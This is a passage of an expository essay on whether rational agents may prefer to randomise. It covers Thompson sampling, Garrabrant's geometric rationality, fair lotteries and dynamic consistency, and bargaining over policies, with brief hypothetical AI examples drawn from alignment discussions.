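Being unpredictable protects the agent. A fixed list of directions would protect it equally well if the opponent couldn't guess the list, and the coin would be useless if the opponent saw how it landed before hiding the reward. The agent also no longer prefers to toss the coin once the opponent has committed to a hiding place. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) point out in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that players who can't commit to a mixed strategy must, in equilibrium, be willing to play each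 of the pure strategies in it.

This defence suits poker and security patrols. It has little bearing on an Atari game, which doesn't adapt to predictions about the player.

### An objective that favours mixing

Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) give a more direct defence in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*. They look for a single objective behind Thompson sampling on two-armed slot machines. Let r be the expected regret of the next round, given the agent's current beliefs and its probability of choosing each arm. Their objective is to minimise S, the expected sum of r² over all rounds. A small S also limits ordinary regret, which is at most √(S × T) after T rounds.

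The problem with one unknown action shows how this changes the result. Let q be the probability of trying action 2 in each round until the agent knows what it pays. Then r = 0.5 + q, because the agent has an expected regret of 0.5 if it never tries the action and 1.5 if it certainly does. The beliefs stay the same until the first trial, which takes 1/q rounds on average, so

S = (0.5 + q)² / q

Trying action 2 at once gives S = 2.25, and waiting one round first gives 2.5. Thompson sampling (q = 1/2) gives S = 2, the lowest possible value. It is therefore strictly better by this objective than every deterministic plan, even though its ordinary expected regret is 2, compared with 1.5 for trying action 2 at once.

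The coin does better because squaring penalises a large expected loss in a single round, r is calculated before the toss, and randomising spreads the expected loss over several rounds. But S then scores probabilities, whereas expected utility scores outcomes and averages them. Scoring each plan in the lottery separately and averaging the scores would give 2.5. Qu and colleagues have therefore found an objective that can strictly favour a lottery, but an agent that took S as its ultimate goal would not be an expected-utility maximiser. They present S as a stand-in for long-run regret, chosen because it is easier to analyse.

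They defend that choice by comparing it with the usual alternative, maximising discounted reward. Discounted reward is linear in q, so the best q is 0 or 1 except when there is a tie. The resulting policy can settle permanently on the worse arm, and its undiscounted regret then grows in proportion to time.

Thompson sampling is equivalent to choosing, in each round, the probabilities that minimise

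r² + c × (expected reward of the next round)

The second term discourages the agent from always taking the arm that looks best. The coefficient c is the covariance between how much better arm 1 is than arm 2 and a marker that is +1 if arm 1 is better and −1 otherwise. It is large when the agent is unsure which arm is better and the difference between them could be large. In the problem above, c is 2, and measuring rewards relative to action 1 turns the expression into (0.5 + q)² − 2q, which is lowest at q = 1/2. If the designer multiplied c by any number other than 1, then for some starting beliefs the agent would commit to one arm while the other might still be better.

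In general, though, Thompson sampling doesn't minimise S. Qu and colleagues approximated the policy that does, for two arms that each pay 0 or 1, with every payout rate equally likely at the start. After 20 rounds, that policy's ordinary regret was more than 30% lower than Thompson sampling's. One reason is that Thompson sampling keeps pulling the second-best arm even when the leading arm pays more on average and would also give the agent more information. They suggest not exploring in those cases, which greatly reduced regret in a test where one arm was already well known. So even under an objective that rewards mixing, the best policy mixes differently from Thompson sampling.

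### Fair lotteries

The proof's other assumption is that only outcomes matter. Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) challenged it with a case about fairness. In the version in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, an impartial person has one indivisible good and must give it to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a fair coin to decide. The person doesn't mind which of them gets it, but many people would choose the coin because it gives both a chance.

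*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) has a similar example, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retells. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben, but prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either child. If a and b are her utilities for Abbie and Ben getting the treat, the toss has expected utility (a + b)/2, which can't be greater than both a and b. No values of a and b fit her preferences, yet the textbook describes those preferences as perfectly rational.

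Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by proposing that chances have diminishing value, so a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If a 50% chance were worth 0.7 to each child, the coin toss would provide a total value of 1.4, while giving the good directly to one child would provide only 1.

The textbook instead redescribes the outcomes. "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the treat because his mother chose him" become two outcomes with different utilities, so the mother maximises expected utility after all. But if outcomes may include how the agent chose, any behaviour can be made to fit the theory. The redescription also breaks von Neumann's method of measuring utility, which relies on how the mother ranks a lottery between two outcomes, because a lottery between "Abbie gets it without a lottery" and "Ben gets it without a lottery" is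 impossible.

West's value function assigns half a chance of reaching the west end exactly half the value of reaching it, so the members' value functions don't treat chances in the way Bradley and Stefánsson describe. A fairness argument for a lottery among policies would have to rest on the claims of people. If West and East carried out the wishes of two people with equal claims, and the agent could satisfy only one of them per episode, a designer could have Diamond's reason for drawing lots. When heads disagree about where a reward is, nobody has a claim to a turn, and fairness gives no reason to follow a mistaken estimate. Diamond's case also concerns a good that can't be shared, so it gives weaker support for a lottery wherever a compromise is available, such as the middle exit.

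### Whether to toss again

An agent that values the toss faces a puzzle once the coin has landed. Suppose it comes up heads, so Abbie should get the treat. The mother still has the same three options: give it to Abbie, give it to Ben, or toss. If she preferred tossing before, it is unclear why she wouldn't prefer it again. Dekel and colleagues describe the general problem and note that it seems worse when one result is less attractive than the other, because the agent would then never carry out the less attractive one. A mother who paid a penny for another toss after every result would lose all her pennies and never give either child the treat.

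An expected-utility maximiser that tosses a coin to break a tie does not have this problem. In the corridor with one reward, it is indifferent between west and east in cell 0. After one step west, it can no longer reach the east end, so continuing is worth 1/2 and turning back is worth 0. It therefore needs no commitment to keep going west, though an agent that draws lots for fairness may need one.

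Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling such a sequence of choices. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment and so tosses again. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later want and plans around it. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if it would choose differently starting afresh.

In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, a decision maker can either give the whole of a good to one person, R, or give up a small part of it and toss a coin to decide whether B or G gets the rest. A concern for equal chances favours the toss. Once the coin has landed, though, giving the whole good to R would avoid the waste. A sophisticated agent that expected to change its mind would give the good to R at the start, and so could never use the coin to be fair.

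According to Dekel and colleagues, Machina replies that later preferences should take account of the risks people have already borne. The toss changes the mother's position because Ben has had his chance. Dekel and colleagues add that this approach conflicts with backward induction, in which an agent works out its last choice first and considers only what can still happen.

Bradley and Stefánsson say that B and G benefit from having had a fair chance, however the coin lands, and that ignoring the result would take this benefit away, so the decision maker has a reason to abide by it. The argument depends on a half chance still having some value to the loser after the coin has landed.

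They also explain why tossing again would be unfair. If heads favours B and the decision maker tosses again only after heads, G's overall chance rises to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. This calculation assumes that the decision maker would have accepted tails. If the decision maker would toss again after either result, the chances stay equal, but the first toss decides nothing, and the decision maker faces the same question of whether to toss again after the second.

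Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, asked people to divide ten blue lottery tickets between two equally deserving households, A and B. Household A already held ten red tickets, and one of the twenty tickets would win a prize. The most common pattern was to give all ten blue tickets to B, then to divide them equally after learning that the winning ticket was blue. The second decision gives A an overall chance of 75%, which undoes the equality created by the first.

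Some participants might not have known they would change their minds, so Andreoni and colleagues let people who had seen their own tendency to switch choose whether to commit themselves. About 40% strictly preferred commitment, and about 30% preferred to stay free to change. Those most likely to switch tended to want to stay free, and many planned the switch in advance. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule, roughly "divide whatever is still undecided equally", rather than a failure of self-control.

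An ensemble that equalised its members' chances of control before every action would be using per-step mixing, and each member's chance of reaching its end of the corridor would fall from 1/2 to 1/8. Per-episode sampling prevents this by storing the name of the drawn member and keeping that member in control for the whole episode. This commits the ensemble to the draw but doesn't give it a reason to keep the commitment. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, observe that such dynamic inconsistencies can arise whenever the fairness of a process differs from the fairness of its outcome. Whether a rational agent may be resolute is also disputed, and Gustafsson (2022) argues against it in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*.

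### From one episode to the next

A coherent agent can behave differently in successive episodes if it has learned something in between. PSRL switches from west to east after finding the west end empty because its beliefs have changed, and its goal can stay the same. But Thompson sampling also switches without learning anything. In the problem with one unknown action, it may take action 1 twice and try action 2 in the third episode, with the same beliefs each time. Those choices fit a single utility function only if the agent is indifferent between the two actions. It isn't indifferent, because trying action 2 immediately is better when the run is long.

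When members have rival goals, switching between them can leave every member worse off. Suppose a gate in the corridor opens one end at a time and stays where the agent leaves it. Moving it lowers the return by 0.1 under both members' value functions. Whenever the draw switches members, the new member moves the gate. This happens in half of all episodes, so each member's expected return falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If each draw lasted for ten episodes, the average loss would be 0.005 per episode, and both members would expect 0.495.

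Arguments for the axioms of expected utility often use such losses. An agent with inconsistent preferences can make a series of trades that each look good at the time and end up with less than it could have had. In the corridor, the two members make the trades in turn. Neither makes a mistake by its own value function, but a single agent that cared equally about both ends would leave the gate alone and go through whichever end was open. Its average return for the two members would be 0.5, with no fees.

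### What an observer could infer

An observer who sees only the agent's movements might still infer much about how it chooses. Economists use random utility models for choices that vary when the options stay the same. In these models, the chooser draws a utility function from a distribution and picks the option that this function ranks highest. The probability of choosing x is then the total probability of the utility functions that rank x first, which is the formula for random dictatorship.

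Under such models, adding an option can make the existing options less likely to be chosen but not more likely, because every drawn utility function either keeps its old favourite or switches to the new option. If opening a door in the middle of the corridor made the agent go west more often, no fixed distribution of utility functions could explain it.

Per-episode sampling and per-step mixing both start west half the time, so the frequency of first steps doesn't show how long a draw lasts. The difference appears in how later choices depend on earlier ones. In dynamic random utility models, such as that of Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), this dependence distinguishes a persistent draw from a fresh one. An early choice helps to predict the next choice if the drawn utility function persists, because it is evidence about that function, but it adds nothing if every choice comes from a fresh,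 independent draw.

In the corridor, if the first step is west, the second is certain to be west under per-episode sampling but has probability 1/2 of being west under per-step mixing. If the program has a 10% chance of redrawing the policy before each step, the second step matches the first 95% of the time. Because West and East never turn round, a single episode in which the agent does so rules out per-episode sampling. Five consecutive episodes without a turn are 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely under per-episode sampling as under per-step mixing. To check whether the draw lasts longer than an episode, the observer can compare first steps across episodes.

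Indifference is harder to rule out. Andreoni and colleagues note that an indifferent person might produce almost any pattern of choices, so they tested whether their participants' preferences were strict. An observer of the corridor could test for indifference by adding a bonus of 0.01 at the west end. A single agent that valued both ends equally would then go west every time, whereas an agent run by a lottery between rival members would still go east half the time, because the member East values its own end at 1.

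The observer could test whether the members disagree about facts or goals by letting the agent discover where the reward is and seeing whether it still goes to both ends. The observer would have to look inside the program to learn whether it stores the name of a drawn member or follows the equivalent single policy that conditions on its own past actions, because no test of behaviour can distinguish the two.

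## The argument that randomising can be rational in itself

An expected-utility maximiser may toss a coin to break a tie, but it never strictly prefers the coin toss to the best single option. In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of online posts, Garrabrant (2022) argues that a rational agent should sometimes strictly prefer to randomise. He uses the title as a name for methods that maximise a geometric average instead of an ordinary one, and he counts Thompson sampling among them.

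### The geometric expectation

An ordinary expectation multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results. The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G(f) = f(x₁)^P(x₁) × f(x₂)^P(x₂) × …

The values of f must be zero or positive. If f is equally likely to be 2 or 8, its ordinary expectation is 5 and its geometric expectation is √(2 × 8) = 4. If any value with a positive probability is zero, the geometric expectation is zero. A gambler who maximises the geometric expectation of wealth, a method known as Kelly betting, therefore never stakes everything on an uncertain bet.

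*The Geometric Expectation*, another post in the series, gives the equivalent form e^(expected value of ln f), so maximising the geometric expectation is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of f.

### Deriving Thompson sampling

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* uses a simple model in which the agent takes one action a day and tries to maximise only that day's reward. It has several hypotheses about the environment, each weighted by its probability given the observations so far. Each hypothesis has a favourite action, the one for which it predicts the highest expected reward. Garrabrant compares three rules:

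- **Expected reward:** average the predicted rewards over all the hypotheses and take the action with the highest average.
- **Plurality:** maximise the ordinary weighted average, over hypotheses, of the probability that the agent takes that hypothesis's favourite.
- **Thompson sampling:** maximise the weighted geometric average of the same probability.

To see why the last rule is Thompson sampling, let wₐ be the total weight of the hypotheses whose favourite is action a, and let pₐ be the probability that the agent takes it. Hypotheses with the same favourite contribute the same factor to the product, so their exponents add up. The logarithm of the objective is then

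the sum of wₐ × ln pₐ over all actions a

Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from action b to action a changes this sum by about

ε × (wₐ/pₐ − w_b/p_b)

At the maximum no such move helps, so the ratio of weight to probability is the same for every action. The weights and the probabilities both sum to 1, so this ratio is 1 and pₐ = wₐ, which means each action's probability is the total weight of the hypotheses that favour it.

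Suppose there are three hypotheses, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a different action is best under each. The table compares some ways of dividing the probability among the three actions.

| Probabilities of the three actions | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.530 | 0.367 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.460 | 0.407 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

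Moving probability to the first action always raises the ordinary average, because each unit of probability contributes 0.6 there and at most 0.3 elsewhere. Plurality therefore always follows the largest bloc. The geometric average is highest when the probabilities match the weights.

The derivation proves that Thompson sampling maximises a particular objective, but not that an agent ought to maximise it. Qu and colleagues derived the same rule from a quite different objective, based on squared regret. In a comment on his post, Garrabrant separates two ingredients of his objective. One reduces each hypothesis to the best action under it, and by itself gives plurality voting. The other is the geometric average, which by itself gives something like Nash bargaining. He says that nothing requires the two to be applied at the same point, and that the argument he knows for combining them is that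 the combination learns well in the long run. Thompson sampling's failure on the six-digit suitcase lock comes from the first ingredient, since plurality voting fails there too.

### Learning that there are no wolves

Garrabrant's argument about learning rests on the earlier example of a false hypothesis about wolves. We can add some numbers. Staying at home gives a reward of 0.5 and walking in the woods gives 1, but the false hypothesis predicts −100 for the woods. Even if it has a weight of only 1%, the expected reward of walking is

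0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

so the expected-reward rule keeps the agent at home. Nothing that happens at home contradicts the false hypothesis, so its weight stays at 1% and the agent never goes out. Plurality has the same problem once the false hypothesis has more than half the weight. Under Thompson sampling, even if the false hypothesis has a weight of 90%, the agent goes out with probability 10% each day. After ten days on average, it finds that there are no wolves and starts walking every day.

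The usual remedy for the other two rules is to add random actions. If the agent acts at random with a fixed probability, it learns the truth but keeps making random mistakes forever. If that probability falls as 1/t on day t, the agent may never learn the truth. Suppose the false hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chance that the agent never acts at random on any of those days is

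(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

and those may be the only days that matter. Thompson sampling explores when the hypotheses disagree and stops when they agree. According to Garrabrant, the share of days on which it explores shrinks to zero, while its probability of taking the right action approaches 1.

He only sketches a proof, so we fill it in here. Suppose the best action beats every other by at least a fixed margin. A hypothesis that ranks another action first must then be wrong about that action's reward, the best action's reward, or both. Thompson sampling gives both actions a positive probability, so evidence against the hypothesis keeps arriving as long as the hypothesis has much weight. The true hypothesis is unlikely to lose much weight, since the chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.

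The argument assumes that the true hypothesis is in the agent's set with a positive weight, that the agent knows its reward function, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent gets good feedback about them. It also assumes one-step choices, and this assumption matters a great deal. If the agent gives the false hypothesis a 1% weight, a walk lowers its expected reward by 0.51 today and raises it by 0.495 on every later day. An expected-reward maximiser that looked ahead would therefore take the walk if at least two days remained after today. An optimistic agent would also take the walk without randomising, because the woods have the higher plausible reward. So the argument favours Thompson sampling over two short-sighted rules, but not over every rule that doesn't randomise.

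The story also assumes that there are no wolves. If the agent's 90% probability of wolves is right, a walk has an expected reward of −89.9, and Thompson sampling still takes it one day in ten. The model gives the agent another choice every day whatever happens, so it leaves out fatal mistakes.

### Single actions or whole policies

Garrabrant's objective doesn't determine how long a draw should last. Suppose a single reward in the corridor is equally likely to be at either end, and let p be the agent's probability of taking West's favourite. The objective is √(p × (1 − p)), which is highest at p = 1/2.

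If the options are single steps, the agent should step west with probability 1/2. Nothing it sees before reaching an end changes the weights, so the same calculation applies at every step, which gives per-step mixing. If the options are whole policies, the agent should follow West's policy for the whole episode with probability 1/2, which is per-episode sampling.

Each procedure scores badly by the other's standard. After a first step west, per-episode sampling gives East's favourite next step no chance and so scores 0 for that step, while per-step mixing scores 1/2. Over complete paths, per-step mixing scores 1/8, the probability it gives each member's favourite path, while per-episode sampling scores 1/2.

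The same ambiguity appears in the work of Ortega and Braun, who choose an agent by minimising relative entropy (KL divergence). They interpret it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode an expert's behaviour with the agent's probabilities instead of the expert's own. If an expert always takes one action and the agent takes it with probability p, the encoding needs −log₂ p extra bits. Minimising the average of this number over experts is then the same as maximising Garrabrant's geometric expectation. Ortega and Braun obtain two different agents from this principle. If they score each expert along the histories that expert would produce, the best agent is equivalent to drawing one expert and keeping it. If they treat past actions as interventions, the best agent redraws at every step. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013), their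 later paper, stresses that such methods still have an overall objective, even though they find the best action under each hypothesis before any averaging.

So the reason for keeping a draw must come from the task. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) extends the argument about learning beyond one-step choices. The agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it for an "effective horizon", and then draws again. This horizon is the number of steps after which only a small fraction ε of the total discounted reward remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 230 steps for ε = 0.1 and 459 for ε = 0.01. The algorithm lowers ε over time, so later draws last longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the idea to Strens, who suggested keeping a hypothesis for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead.

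### Trading off and sharing

Garrabrant's rule takes ordinary averages within each hypothesis and geometric averages between hypotheses. Under a hypothesis that gives rain a probability of 1/2, the best action is the one with the highest average result over rain and sunshine, and half the choices aren't reserved for rain. Garrabrant calls the line between the two kinds of averaging the AM-GM boundary, for arithmetic and geometric mean. Parts on the same side of the boundary may "exploit" one another, meaning that one may get nothing if this raises the total, while parts on different sides are each entitled to a share.

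Moving the boundary can change those shares. In the earlier example, three separate hypotheses get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If we merge the last two into one hypothesis with a weight of 0.4, it has a single favourite, which may well be the action that the heavier part favoured. The shares are then 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If we merge all three, one action gets everything. But dividing a hypothesis into ten identical copies, each with a tenth of its weight, changes nothing, because the exponents still add up to the same total. (The second copy of West in the earlier example changed the outcome because it brought extra weight with it.)

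On this view, an ensemble contains as many agents as it has parts with separate claims, however many networks or heads it has. Ten heads inside one boundary are one agent with uncertain beliefs, while West and East are two agents sharing a body if they have different goals and separate claims. Garrabrant warns against drawing the boundary too widely, as the expected-reward rule does, and also too narrowly, since an agent might then take actions in proportion to their utilities and never maximise anything. He thinks the right boundary depends on context, and says he lets some parts of himself exploit one another but not others.

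Commenters on *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* suggest using ordinary averages where the parts have a common scale and geometric averages where they don't. By that standard, the heads of bootstrapped DQN call for an ordinary average because they share a reward, so only the benefits for learning would justify picking one at random each episode. The case for giving each part a separate share fits rival goals without a common scale much better. One commenter finds it strange to treat one person's different beliefs as incommensurable, while another finds this reasonable.

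### Alice and Bob

Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing actions. On 27 November 2022, three days after publishing that post, Garrabrant extended the idea to preferences between lotteries. He starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, each with values in a bounded interval, here 0 to 1. A lottery's score is the geometric average, over those functions, of its expected utility under each one. Ordinary expected utility is the special case with one function.

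In the corridor with rival goals, always going west gives West 1 and East 0, so it scores √(1 × 0) = 0. Always going east also scores 0. Choosing by a fair coin gives each member 0.5 in expectation and scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The agent so strictly prefers the coin to always going either way, which violates the independence axiom.

This argument does not defend random dictatorship in general. If the corridor has a door worth 0.8 to both members, the door scores 0.8 and the agent takes it, but a random dictatorship never would. Thompson sampling corresponds to the special case in which each member's utility is 1 if the agent takes that member's favourite and 0 otherwise.

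Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice would rather move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit the story:

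| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With equal weights, Boston scores √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.45 and Atlanta √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35, so the couple prefer Boston. Their preference reverses when each city is instead the fallback to an 80% chance of California. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.44 and Bob's is 0.84, for a score of 0.608. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 0.40 and 0.90, for a score of 0.600.

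A critic might try to turn this into a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the couple poorer for nothing. Once they learn that Bob hasn't got the job, the critic offers to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse. Bob did very well in the worlds where he got the job, and the couple still take those worlds into account, so they keep to the policy they chose in advance. Garrabrant adds that if they hadn't considered the question beforehand, they could follow the policy they would have chosen.

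### Whether keeping to the policy is rational

A later essay, *On The Independence Axiom*, explains what this reply gives up. Hammond showed in 1988 that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the independence axiom. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out its plans. Consequentialism, in the sense used here, requires each choice to depend only on what is still possible. Alice and Bob keep dynamic consistency but drop consequentialism. An agent that always carries out its original plan can't be money-pumped by offers to change course, so avoiding money pumps doesn't require the independence axiom. The essay also quotes a December 2022 comment in which Garrabrant calls expected utility maximisation a mistake because every argument for it that he knows assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities they have ruled out.

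In the comments on the essay, one reader cites Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. When the time comes to move to Atlanta, either the couple prefer Boston and act against their own preferences, or their preferences have changed and they are no longer defending the original ones. The essay's author answers that such an agent's preferences are over whole courses of events and never change. Another reader objects that an agent that drops consequentialism passes up an available option it likes better, which is much the same fault that makes money pumps worrying.

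### Preferences or rules for sharing

One commenter argues that ordinary expected utility theory can account for the Alice and Bob example if the couple's utilities depend on the facts. Their joint utility function could follow Bob's preferences if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. They would then choose Atlanta as the fallback without violating any axiom. The commenter finds it odd for preferences to depend on an agent's beliefs.

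Garrabrant's idea of fairness, however, requires the choice of fallback to depend on the odds of the job offer. With the utilities above and only a 20% chance of the job, Boston becomes the better fallback, by 0.490 to 0.449, because Bob's expected utility from California is now too low for him to give up Boston as well. If a utility function depends only on whether the offer came, the best fallback is the same at any odds.

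Another objection is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, so that both would be better off than under the agreement. Garrabrant accepts that if the couple could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and one should compensate the other. But he deliberately chose an example where the decision is too big for that kind of compensation. He also asks whether his critic thinks Bob can have preferences but the couple can't. The question matters because he believes a single person may also have parts that deserve fair treatment.

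One commenter answers him with a theorem that Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. If a group and all its members satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A lottery never scores higher on such a sum than the best of its possible outcomes. The commenter concludes that multiplying utilities is a method of governance that is useful for practical reasons, and that calling the result a group's preferences causes confusion.

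Harsanyi's theorem can't refute Garrabrant by itself, because it assumes that the group satisfies the axiom he rejects. But the distinction between preferences and governance applies well to an ensemble. A designer can use a lottery to give rival goals equal shares without attributing a preference for randomising to the ensemble as a whole.

Another commenter gives an example with two AI systems, one that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants the same for staples. They can't both succeed. If they merged into a system that maximised the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. A reply proposes that they toss a trusted coin and then build a system with only the winner's goal. This is a random dictatorship with a single draw whose result is permanent.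 The system they build never has to prefer a lottery, because the draw takes place before it exists.

### Bargaining over whole policies

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, keeps the concern for fairness without giving up the axioms. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that looks best by its initial beliefs and doesn't revise those beliefs as evidence arrives. Demski worries that a powerful AI using UDT might never act on what it learns about human values.

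In his example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the system will soon find out which. Under each hypothesis about their values, what the system would do in the world where the other hypothesis is true also matters. Rainbows are worth 100 per world if humans value rainbows, and puppies are worth 90 per world if humans value puppies. The expected value is 100 for always making rainbows, 90 for always making puppies, and 95 for making whatever humans turn out to value. A system following UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

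Demski instead has the hypotheses bargain over complete policies. The fallback is the policy of an agent that does update on evidence, and that agent could use Thompson sampling. The system chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. In the example, making what humans value gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Neither can get more without the other getting less, so the system keeps the fallback.

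No other policy is better for one hypothesis without being worse for another, so the chosen policy also maximises expected utility for some set of weights on the hypotheses. Demski therefore describes his proposal as consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, unlike Garrabrant's. The weights come from the bargain and may differ from the system's actual beliefs. In the corridor with rival goals and no door, West, East and every lottery between them tie under equal weights. Bargaining from a fallback of zero selects the even lottery, so the agent would run it without strictly preferring it to the other options.

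One commenter sees no problem to solve, because if both hypotheses care equally about both worlds, the system should make rainbows, which take fewer resources to make. Demski answers that this maximises the system's own estimate but would be a catastrophe if humans really value puppies. He acknowledges a different weakness, which arises when two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities. No policy benefits both, so the product of gains can't rise above zero, and the system has no reason to choose a policy that would help all the others.
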